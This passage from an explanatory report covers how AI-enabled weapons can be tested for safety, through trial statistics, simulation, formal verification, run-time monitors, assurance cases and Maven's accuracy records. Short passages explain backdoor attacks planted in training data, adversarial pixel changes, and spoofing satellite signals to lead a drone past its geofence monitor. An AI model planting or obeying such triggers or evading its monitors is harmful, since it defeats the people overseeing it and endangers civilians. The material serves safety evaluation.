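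The same shortcut would be unreliable for weapons. A developer could require two recognition models to agree before the weapon fires, show with 299 clean trials each that neither is wrong more than once in 100 times, and multiply those rates to claim a joint error rate of 1 in 10,000. But two models that learned from similar pictures will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the joint rate could be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000, testers would have to run the pair together about 30,000 times without a joint error.

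Finding and fixing faults one by one gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times as long as the software would then run, on average, before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. The common faults show up early, leaving rare ones that can take extremely long to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

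These results show that a few hundred successful flights can't support a claim of near-perfect safety, but they don't show that testing weapons is hopeless. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 attacks is far easier to demonstrate than a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and 30,000 trials are possible for a cheap, reusable drone with fixed software.

### Ways to need fewer trials

**Simulation.** A computer can run a million simulated attacks in the time it takes to arrange a few real ones. The results apply to real attacks only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the weapon fail. If one real street in 1,000 contains something the simulator leaves out, such as glare from a wet road, and the weapon fails there every time, the real error rate is at least 1 in 1,000 even if the weapon makes no errors in simulation.

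Littlewood and Strigini describe handling such an assumption cautiously by counting every case that violates it as a failure. The bound is then roughly the simulated error rate plus the share of real situations that the simulator doesn't cover. Testers could estimate this share from recorded street scenes, which are much cheaper than flights. But to show that the share is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent scenes and a reliable way to tell whether the simulator covers each one.

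**Provoking rare failures.** Testers can concentrate on the conditions in which they expect trouble. If low sun occurs on 1% of flights, 299 clean trials in low sun put the error rate there below 1%. Low sun then adds at most 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. This takes about a hundredth as many trials as showing the same limit across all flights, but the testers have to know how often low sun occurs, and an enemy may make it more common by choosing to move at dusk. The testers also have to assume that the weapon is safe on the other 99% of flights, which would take about 30,000 more trials to show.

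Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, because a lighter load is less dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no such measure of stress. A model that recognises an ambulance in fog may still misread one in sunshine. Tests designed to provoke failures are therefore much better at showing that a weapon is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

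Bayesian statistics can take earlier evidence into account by starting from a prior belief about the error rate and updating it with the test results. In a simple version, the prior counts as b extra clean trials, so n clean trials of the new model give an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/(n + b). If an earlier model passed 27,000 trials and the new one is just as safe, 3,000 more are enough for the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the earlier trials deserve only a tenth of that weight, the same 3,000 trials support a bound of only about 1 in 1,900. Someone has to choose the weight, and the developer has an interest in a high one.

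Littlewood and Strigini favour Bayesian methods but show how little these help without strong prior evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To conclude from the same test that it will probably last a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed that already. A good record with similar products doesn't help much either. By their formula, if a company's last five drones all met a strict limit, the chance that the sixth will is only six in seven.

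**Accepting a looser limit.** Showing that a weapon meets a limit of 1 in 100 takes only 299 trials without a mistake, which is practical for many weapons. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a force from the enemy also makes faults more likely. Accepting a looser limit assumes that a mistake would do little harm or that the weapon will rarely be in a position to make one.

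A commander can sometimes make that assumption true. If civilians are present in at most 1 in 100 of the attacks in an area, and the weapon hits them in at most 1 in 100 of those cases, it will hit civilians in at most 1 in 10,000 attacks there. Testers can establish the second figure with 299 trials if they put civilian vehicles or dummies in every one. British nuclear regulators used similar reasoning around 1990. Their guidelines did not let plant designers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms.

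This is probably the most practical of the four replies, but the first figure has to come from surveillance of the area and can change in an afternoon, for example when refugees start using a road.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also rely on machine learning and can kill people, and their makers have collected far more safety data than any armed force has published. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to these cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about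 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of more than 1,000), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to compare deaths alone, which is broadly consistent with the RAND calculation.

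The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, independently checked an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 4% higher than human drivers'.

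Several conditions made this evidence possible. US law requires companies to report crashes, and the other people involved can report them too. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which most of its competitors don't, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Police and traffic records provide a benchmark for human drivers, which covered 222 billion miles in the IIHS study. Most mistakes also do little damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The company could therefore expand gradually and learn from minor crashes.

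Most of this is missing in war, where an attack drone usually destroys itself along with its target, often in a place that investigators can't reach. The force that launched it may not want to know what it hit. There is also no comparable record of soldiers' mistakes. And an enemy tries to make a weapon fail, whereas other drivers try to avoid colliding with a robotaxi.

Even Waymo's evidence doesn't meet the condition that the system stay unchanged, because the analysis pools many software releases. The 82% is therefore an average across them. For each new release, the company relies on pre-deployment tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

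This record still gives a good deal of support to people who are hopeful about AI weapons. It shows that a complex machine-learning system can become much safer than people at a dangerous task, and that outsiders can confirm it. Armed forces could copy some of the conditions by starting with interceptor drones over empty fields, saving the video from every flight, and requiring units to report mistakes and near misses. In a large war, the weapons would be used often enough to produce useful statistics if someone records the outcomes.

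Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, draws a more sceptical lesson from driverless cars. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (Cummings, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sorts driverless-car crashes in California in 2023 by cause. In half of them, the car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and the driver behind ran into it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Designers hadn't anticipated either type, and both emerged only on real roads. The other 17% came from missed detections and bad planning, which designers had anticipated.

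These are shares of crashes, so they can't show whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The full IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that driverless Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. If other kinds of crash fall even more, rear-end collisions will make up a larger share of crashes even though they happen less often.

Cummings also argues that nobody can call AI a better driver than people, because remote staff help every company's cars. This matters much more for weapons than for road safety. The crash figures measure the cars and the remote help together, and together they do better than human drivers. But a weapon may have to work without help, because it moves too fast for anyone to step in or has lost its radio link.

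Cummings's point about unanticipated failures seems right and counts against relying on simulation, because engineers can't deliberately simulate a problem that nobody has thought of. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on detailed test procedures, partly because armed forces don't share data on how their systems perform. She doesn't want to ban AI weapons. A test range that ran 3,000 realistic trials would have a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, even one that nobody had predicted, but only about a 3% chance of exposing one that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

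## Formal proof, run-time limits and assurance cases

Trials provide evidence about the situations that testers sampled and possibly about similar ones. Engineers can cover some untried situations by proving that a program behaves in a certain way for every input of a given kind. They can also add a simple monitor that stops the weapon at a fixed limit, whatever its learned software does. An assurance case combines such results with test data in a written argument that the weapon is safe enough.

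### Proving something about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Most image-recognition models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the property that researchers most often try to prove for them is *local robustness*. Take a picture x with brightness values x₁, x₂ and so on, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every picture x′ for which

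|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A toy network shows how such a proof works. Its pictures have two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and it computes

a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = a − b

It labels the picture "tank" if the score is positive and "ambulance" otherwise. For the picture (0.7, 0.3) the score is 1.1, so the label is "tank". If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then a is at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and b is at most 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.6, which proves, without testing each picture, that every picture in this range gets the label "tank".

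If each pixel can change by up to 0.25, the same arithmetic gives a score of at least −0.15, which doesn't prove that the label holds. The bound is too loose because it uses x₁ = 0.45 to make a small and x₁ = 0.95 to make b large, and one pixel can't have both values. A verification tool splits the range and calculates a bound for each part. For x₁ between 0.45 and 0.7 the score is at least 0.1, and for x₁ between 0.7 and 0.95 it is at least 0.35, so the label holds. A real network can need an enormous number of splits, and tools often run out of time.

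The proof would be just as valid if the original picture showed an ambulance that the network had mistaken for a tank. It would then show that the network makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. A tool solves a problem by proving that a network has a given property or by finding an input that violates it. In the main track, the best tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations.

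Image classifiers with between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights accounted for 400 of these problems. The best tool left only 209 problems unsolved in total, so it must have solved at least 191 of the 400. Tools can therefore handle networks of this size for some pictures. The largest network had 138 million weights but accounted for only 18 problems, so the totals don't show whether any tool solved one. Large language models typically have billions of weights or more.

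Drones often use object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture. The competition included a version of YOLO, a popular detector, but this version had a much smaller network in place of the main part to make verification easier, and its input pictures measured only 52 by 52 pixels.

These proofs also cover only tiny changes. One set of problems used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of things, such as trucks and birds. A network trained specially to make proofs easier labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the best tool could prove that the correct label survives any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%. In another set, the task was to prove that a label survives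 a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone at 100 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example, although the winner did so only once. Many also model arithmetic as exact, while real chips round their results. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for the tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

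### Why "is a civilian" has no formula

To prove that a weapon never attacks civilians, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those inputs that show civilians. Aviation engineers sometimes have such a formula. The competition's problems include ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. An engineer can require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, because each of those conditions is a limit on one or more of the numbers.

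A camera supplies only brightness values, and nobody knows how to write "civilian" as a condition on those values. If someone did, the weapon could use that condition instead of a learned model.

Civilian status often isn't visible, so better mathematics wouldn't solve this. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard sheep may look exactly like a fighter on the way to an ambush. A civilian lorry becomes a lawful target if the enemy uses it to carry ammunition, and a soldier who surrenders stops being one. If two identical pictures require different answers, a program that uses only the pictures can't get both right, so it can't be proved correct.

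Researchers can use generated images as a substitute for real ones and try to prove how a classifier behaves on them. In one set of competition problems, they joined a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that produces slanted versions of a digit. Verification tools then tried to prove that the classifier correctly identifies every slanted version within a certain range. Engineers could in principle do the same with a network that generates images of ambulances in snow. The proof would cover only the images this network can generate, so testers would still have to check whether real ambulances in snow look like them, and the same limit applies to simulators.

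### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

Weapons also contain a lot of ordinary code, such as code to decode video, read radio messages and arm the warhead. Proofs about such code have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

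The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. An earlier and much deeper proof, for the seL4 operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

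OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could review that by hand, but a proof checker can do it automatically. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker itself is small enough for people to verify.

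Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads the text format XML. Some military messages use XML, and an enemy who can send a drone a malformed message might use an error like that to crash the drone or take it over.

An armed force could now reasonably demand such proofs for the code that reads a drone's messages and decodes its video. Ground computers could have them too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire program on x86 processors, the type in most servers. When developers retrain the model, they have to start its trials again, but a proof about the code usually remains valid.

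The 123 libraries may still contain other bugs. The proofs cover particular ways of calling each library, in a program that does one thing at a time on a modelled processor, while a drone's computer usually does many things at once. More importantly, a program that satisfies the no-crash statement can still give wrong answers. For example, it could multiply the weights correctly but label an ambulance "tank".

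Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove. Their company sells verification, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the argument fits weapons well. Engineers can specify precisely what a message reader should do, but even if AI could write proofs effortlessly, nobody would know what to ask it to prove about target recognition.

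### Monitors that take over

Engineers can accept a learned controller they don't fully trust if a simpler system limits what it can do. In *run-time assurance*, a small monitor checks the controller while it operates and switches control to a simple backup when the system reaches a set boundary. F-16 fighters have a system of this type, which takes over from the human pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several pilots' lives.

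Suppose a drone must stay inside a geofence, which is a boundary drawn on its map, and a learned controller steers it at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the drone's position, speed and direction, and calculates whether the drone could still turn away before the fence. If it is flying straight at the fence in still air, it needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (g × tan φ) + e

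where v is the speed, t the time it takes to begin the turn, g the acceleration due to gravity, φ the angle at which the drone banks and e the largest expected error in its position. With a delay of one second, a bank of 45 degrees and a position error of 20 metres, d is 28 + 79 + 20 = 127 metres. A wind of 10 metres a second towards the fence would carry the drone about 60 metres further, so the engineers might set the take-over line at 200 metres.

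When the drone reaches that line, the monitor switches control from the learned controller to a simple autopilot that turns the drone back. The learned controller resumes steering only when the drone is well inside the fence, so that control doesn't keep switching between the two.

Engineers can prove that this design keeps the drone inside the fence without knowing anything about the learned controller. The proof allows for every command the controller could give, so retraining the controller doesn't affect it. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stay within the time and area the commander intended, and a monitor is probably the best way to meet that requirement.

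The proof depends on its assumptions about wind, position and working machinery. An enemy who fakes satellite signals to shift the drone's apparent position by two kilometres can lead it two kilometres past the fence without triggering the monitor. Engineers could have the monitor compare satellite navigation with another method and disarm the warhead if the two disagree. But then the enemy could disarm every drone by jamming the signals, making the weapon safe but unreliable. A force losing drones this way will be tempted to switch the monitor off. The drone may also have no time to turn away in the last 50 metres of a dive, so the monitor has to act earlier.

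Similar monitors can detect that a drone is too low, has been flying too long, has lost its link or is still too close to its own troops to arm. The monitors can also block attacks within a set distance of known hospitals. Each check compares a measurement with a limit.

A wrong target is harder to detect because no simple measurement distinguishes an ambulance from a troop carrier of the same size and speed. A monitor that checks only the geofence, time limit and position fix would detect no fault in a drone diving at an ambulance within those limits. To catch the error, the monitor would have to recognise vehicles itself, which in practice means using a second learned model that engineers can't fully verify either and that may make the same mistakes as the first.

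Interceptor drones are a partial exception. A monitor could block one from attacking anything slower than 120 km/h or less than 100 metres above the ground. This would rule out attacks on people and nearly all road vehicles, but not on light aircraft. It would also let some low-flying Shaheds through.

Engineers need another source of evidence for the choice of targets on the ground. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap for military testers, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) suggest treating systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate like medical residents. A force would first field the least risky function under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. For example, a drone might search an area while an operator chooses the targets, and log each vehicle it would have attacked on its own. Someone would still have to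 find out what those vehicles were, since the operator can be wrong too.

### An assurance case for a loitering drone

An *assurance case* is a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) build a process for the Pentagon around such cases. Most of the team worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The top-level claim in each case is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life.

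The framework is meant to speed up fielding, partly by having teams reuse safety, security and legal documents they already produce. It also addresses a weakness in separate reviews. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look for familiar software holes while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without asking whether a sticker that confuses its camera could make it move dangerously.

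Consider a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds a target. This one looks for self-propelled guns and attacks them without asking an operator. Its makers claim that on farmland it will hit a civilian vehicle in at most 1 in 1,000 attacks. With invented but plausible evidence, a short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its area and stops after 40 minutes | A proof for the monitor and 60 flights under jamming | The monitor overrides the learned controller and disarms the drone if it loses its position |
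| A malformed radio message cannot crash it | A machine-checked proof for the message reader | The proof covers every message up to the maximum length |
| It mistakes at most 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for a gun | Tests on 299 different civilian vehicles without a mistake | The zero-failure formula gives this limit with 95% confidence |
| It sees on average at most one civilian vehicle per ten attacks | Surveillance in the hour before launch | Few vehicles use the farm tracks, and little changes in 40 minutes |

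At one vehicle per ten attacks and one mistake per 100 vehicles, the drone would make one mistaken strike per 1,000 attacks. A full case would also have to show that the drone hits guns, because the framework's claim covers usefulness as well as risk.

The proofs are the strongest evidence in the table, but they support only the first two rows. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the 299 test vehicles resemble those the drone will meet. Suppose the makers tested in spring and the army uses the drone in August, when combine harvesters are in the fields. A harvester with its unloading pipe swung out looks a little like a gun with a long barrel. If the model mistakes every harvester for a gun, and one vehicle in five is a harvester, the drone will hit a civilian vehicle in about 1 in 50 attacks, which is 20 times the claimed limit.

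More traffic could also raise the rate to 1 in 50, if the drone sees two civilian vehicles per attack instead of one per ten attacks. A commander can see traffic on the surveillance video and cancel the launch, but the video would not show how the model labels harvesters.

Kapusta and colleagues want developers to repeat their checks periodically or after relevant events, because both the model and its surroundings change. For this drone, relevant events should include every retraining and the start of the harvest, although the harvest will prompt a check only if someone has thought of it beforehand.

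### Who checks the argument

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect evidence for it, so they are unlikely to look for situations where it fails. Under the framework's definitions, a system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and accept the case for it, so a persuasive but mistaken case could be enough.

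This happened with a British Nimrod, a military reconnaissance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case, an older kind of assurance case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger of such a fire. Those responsible for the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

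Defenders of assurance cases reply that someone independent should try to break the argument. A challenge team for the loitering drone could get 100 flights and choose any civilian vehicles to test. It would get more credit for each mistake it found than for a clean report. A team that talked to local farmers would probably try a harvester. Finding one vehicle that the model reliably misidentifies would help the approving official more than another 299 clean tests on vehicles the makers chose.

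The Nimrod case had an independent adviser too, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work without properly checking it. So challengers need a reason to find faults as well as a separate employer. They also need access to the system. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers get rights to a system's decision software and data, because companies' claims of commercial secrecy had already kept testers from seeing how several systems worked. A written case at least gives challengers a list of assumptions to attack, which a summary of test results usually doesn't.

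## Laboratory tests of target recognition

Nobody can write a formula that identifies a tank or a civilian in a picture, so most evidence about how well a recognition model works comes from running it on pictures that people have already labelled. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and they usually produce a percentage that is easy to misread.

### How testers score a model

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and adds a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers run it on pictures that the developer didn't use for training and compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. They commonly count a detection as correct if the label is right and the overlap between the two boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. Any other detection is a false alarm, and any labelled object without a correct detection is a miss.

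Suppose the pictures contain 200 tanks. The model finds 180 of them and also puts 60 "tank" boxes on other things. Its *detection rate*, also called recall, is 180/200, or 90%. Its *precision*, the share of its "tank" boxes that are correct, is 180/240, or 75%.

Users can hide boxes with low confidence scores by setting a threshold. With a higher threshold, the same model might find only 140 tanks but raise only 10 false alarms, for a detection rate of 70% and a precision of 93%. Testers often combine the two figures into an F1 score:

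F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 82% at the lower threshold and 80% at the higher one, even though one setting raises six times as many false alarms as the other. An official who sees only the F1 score can't tell which setting would endanger more civilians.

The Pentagon uses F1 as one of the measures in its laboratory tests, according to a talk by Jane Pinelis, then its AI testing chief. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises the talk. Testers run a company's model on pictures reserved for testing, then vary the pictures and try to deceive the model. They check separately whether it performs as well in other environments. A participant in the same workshop said that terms such as "F1" and "false positives" were new to many Air Force testers.

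A score also depends on who labelled the pictures. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, told The Wire China that Maven first used military volunteers, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages Maven's image recognition, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

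The labels can also be too coarse for the decision. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, points out that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that something is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. In Ukraine, for example, both sides use the T-72.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. US forces attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, and that the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. In a laboratory test, the detection would count as correct whether or not the men were civilians, because the object was a vehicle.

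### What 95% accuracy means to an operator

A hypothetical model examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. It correctly classifies 95% of the targets and 95% of the other objects.

| | Targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as targets | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because 5% of the 9,900 non-targets is 495, while 95% of the 100 targets is 95. A model that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the objects correctly.

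In general, if a share r of the objects are targets, d is the detection rate and f is the share of other objects that the model wrongly flags,

precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

This model's precision is 95% if half of the objects in a test set are targets, but only 16% if one object in 100 is a target. To raise precision to 90% in the second case, developers would have to reduce f, the share of non-targets that the model labels as targets, from 5% to about 0.1%. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of targets than a real landscape does, because developers collect pictures of the things they want to find.

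Police in Roseville, California, had a similar experience with AI cameras that read licence plates. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that 71% of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars used in crimes were wrong. This was probably partly because such cars are rare, although an outdated list of stolen cars would also produce false alerts.

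For a system that searches large areas, the number of incorrect detections per square kilometre is more useful than a percentage. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 400 square kilometres would produce 4,000 incorrect detections. If the area held 40 real targets and the software found them all, 99% of its detections would be wrong. Analysts could dismiss many of these at a glance, but doing so would still take time.

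### Maven's published scores

Maven's accuracy figures come mostly from journalists. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that a few days into an early trial in the Middle East in 2017, the software was identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, it was correct about 80% of the time. But in early use in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Manson's book, as cited by Kraus in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

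In the best-known comparison with people, Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats these figures and adds that the training data came mainly from deserts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven's score fell below 30% in snow.

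Manson later reported that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores were between 10% and 30% until companies retrained the models on new satellite pictures. The models had trouble with snow and couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't be used to check whether a strike had worked.

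These numbers are hard to interpret because the public accounts omit how many pictures the testers used and what counted as correct. If "60%" is a detection rate, it doesn't measure false alarms. Manson also told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its models because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure provides a baseline for only one group of analysts.

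Although analysts recognized 84% of targets and the software only 60%, an army could still find more targets with the software. If analysts have time to look at one picture in ten, they will find about 8% of all the targets, while software that examines every picture will find 60%. Speed can also protect civilians. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. One video can't show how often this would happen, but it is a good reason to have the software check video alongside analysts.

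There seems to be no comparable public score for the models in use in 2026. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detection as having "high accuracy". Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the agency, calls the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly, but gives no error rates. Manson writes that accuracy on ships "is not where anyone would want it to be", even though the US military has collected huge numbers of pictures of Chinese vessels since 2023. Officials have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer, but a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the model does so.

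### Snow, new cameras and camouflage

The drops in the Philippines and Ukraine are examples of distribution shift. Training rewards a model for using anything in the pictures that helps predict the label. If nearly every tank in the training pictures stands on sand, the model may rely partly on the sand, or on the sharp, dark shadow a tank casts there. Snow covers the sand, softens the shadow and hides part of the tank's outline. A person who knows what a tank is can allow for these changes, but training may never have required the model to distinguish the tank from its surroundings.

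A new camera can have the same effect even if nothing else has changed. If one pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long. From three times the height it is 23 pixels long, and details such as the shape of the turret may disappear. An infrared camera records heat, so a truck with a warm engine looks different from the same truck after a cold night, and a model trained on colour pictures has no examples of either.

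Some changes are much less obvious. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) mentions dirt on a sensor, slow changes in the landscape and updates to a camera's software. Manson says a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera.

Researchers can measure the effect by testing a model on pictures from a later time or another place than its training pictures. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on satellite pictures from around the world, taken before 2013, to recognise 62 types of building and land use. It was right about 60% of the time on new places from the same years, 53% on pictures from 2016 onwards, and only about 32% on the later pictures from Africa. No one was trying to fool it, and an official who knew only the 60% figure would not have known that the model did much worse in Africa.

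Testers can also add artificial fog, snow or blur to existing pictures, which lets them compare the same scene with and without it. This helps reveal weaknesses, but artificial snow doesn't bury a vehicle's wheels or show its tracks, as real snow can.

An enemy can change its camouflage after seeing what works, for example by painting vehicles, covering them with nets, welding cages to them or building decoys. Test results with last year's nets are therefore weak evidence of how well a system will recognize targets under this year's. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed collections of pictures can quickly become obsolete, and that secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need to retrain them.

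Detection scores in Ukraine began to recover after the companies received new pictures for retraining. But according to the review of Manson's book, one model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and an army may not have them when a war starts. The models would then perform worst in the opening days, when commanders most want to move fast.

### Deliberate deception

Someone who can calculate how each pixel affects a model's score can change many pixels slightly, all in the direction that favours the wrong label. People may not notice the changes. Altering a physical object can also make a model misclassify it. The National Academies cite an experiment in which a model classified a stop sign that researchers had altered as a speed limit sign.

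An enemy can also interfere before the weapon reaches the battlefield. In a *backdoor* attack, someone plants examples in the training data that teach the model to fail when a particular trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. The National Academies consider it impractical to test for every possible trigger. They recommend protecting the training data and monitoring the model for falling performance during use.

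Defences have a poor record. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published ones and found that seven worked mainly by hiding the information an attacker would use. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more. Most of the inventors had tested their defence against standard attacks but hadn't tried hard enough to design an attack specifically against it.

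DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the GARD programme to find defences that work against many kinds of deception and to build shared tools for testing them. The best-established defence, including deceptive pictures in training, makes a model harder to fool with similar tricks but usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. In 2025 DARPA began another programme, SABER, to build a team that attacks AI systems under realistic battlefield conditions, because most earlier work had taken place in laboratories.

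It isn't clear how much the cleverest attacks matter in war. A pattern that fools a model in the laboratory may fail when seen from another angle or under a layer of mud, and the enemy may not know which model a drone carries. Decoys and smoke are simpler ways to fool it. The National Academies note that ordinary hacking often poses a larger threat than these new methods. Still, a test team that fails to fool a model has shown only that its attempts didn't work. A determined enemy has more time and can learn from every drone it captures.

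### Whether the model knows when it is wrong

A confidence score looks like a warning system. If the screen shows "gun, 60%", the operator can look again. Many classifiers calculate the score by giving each label k an internal score z and converting these scores into shares:

confidence in k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

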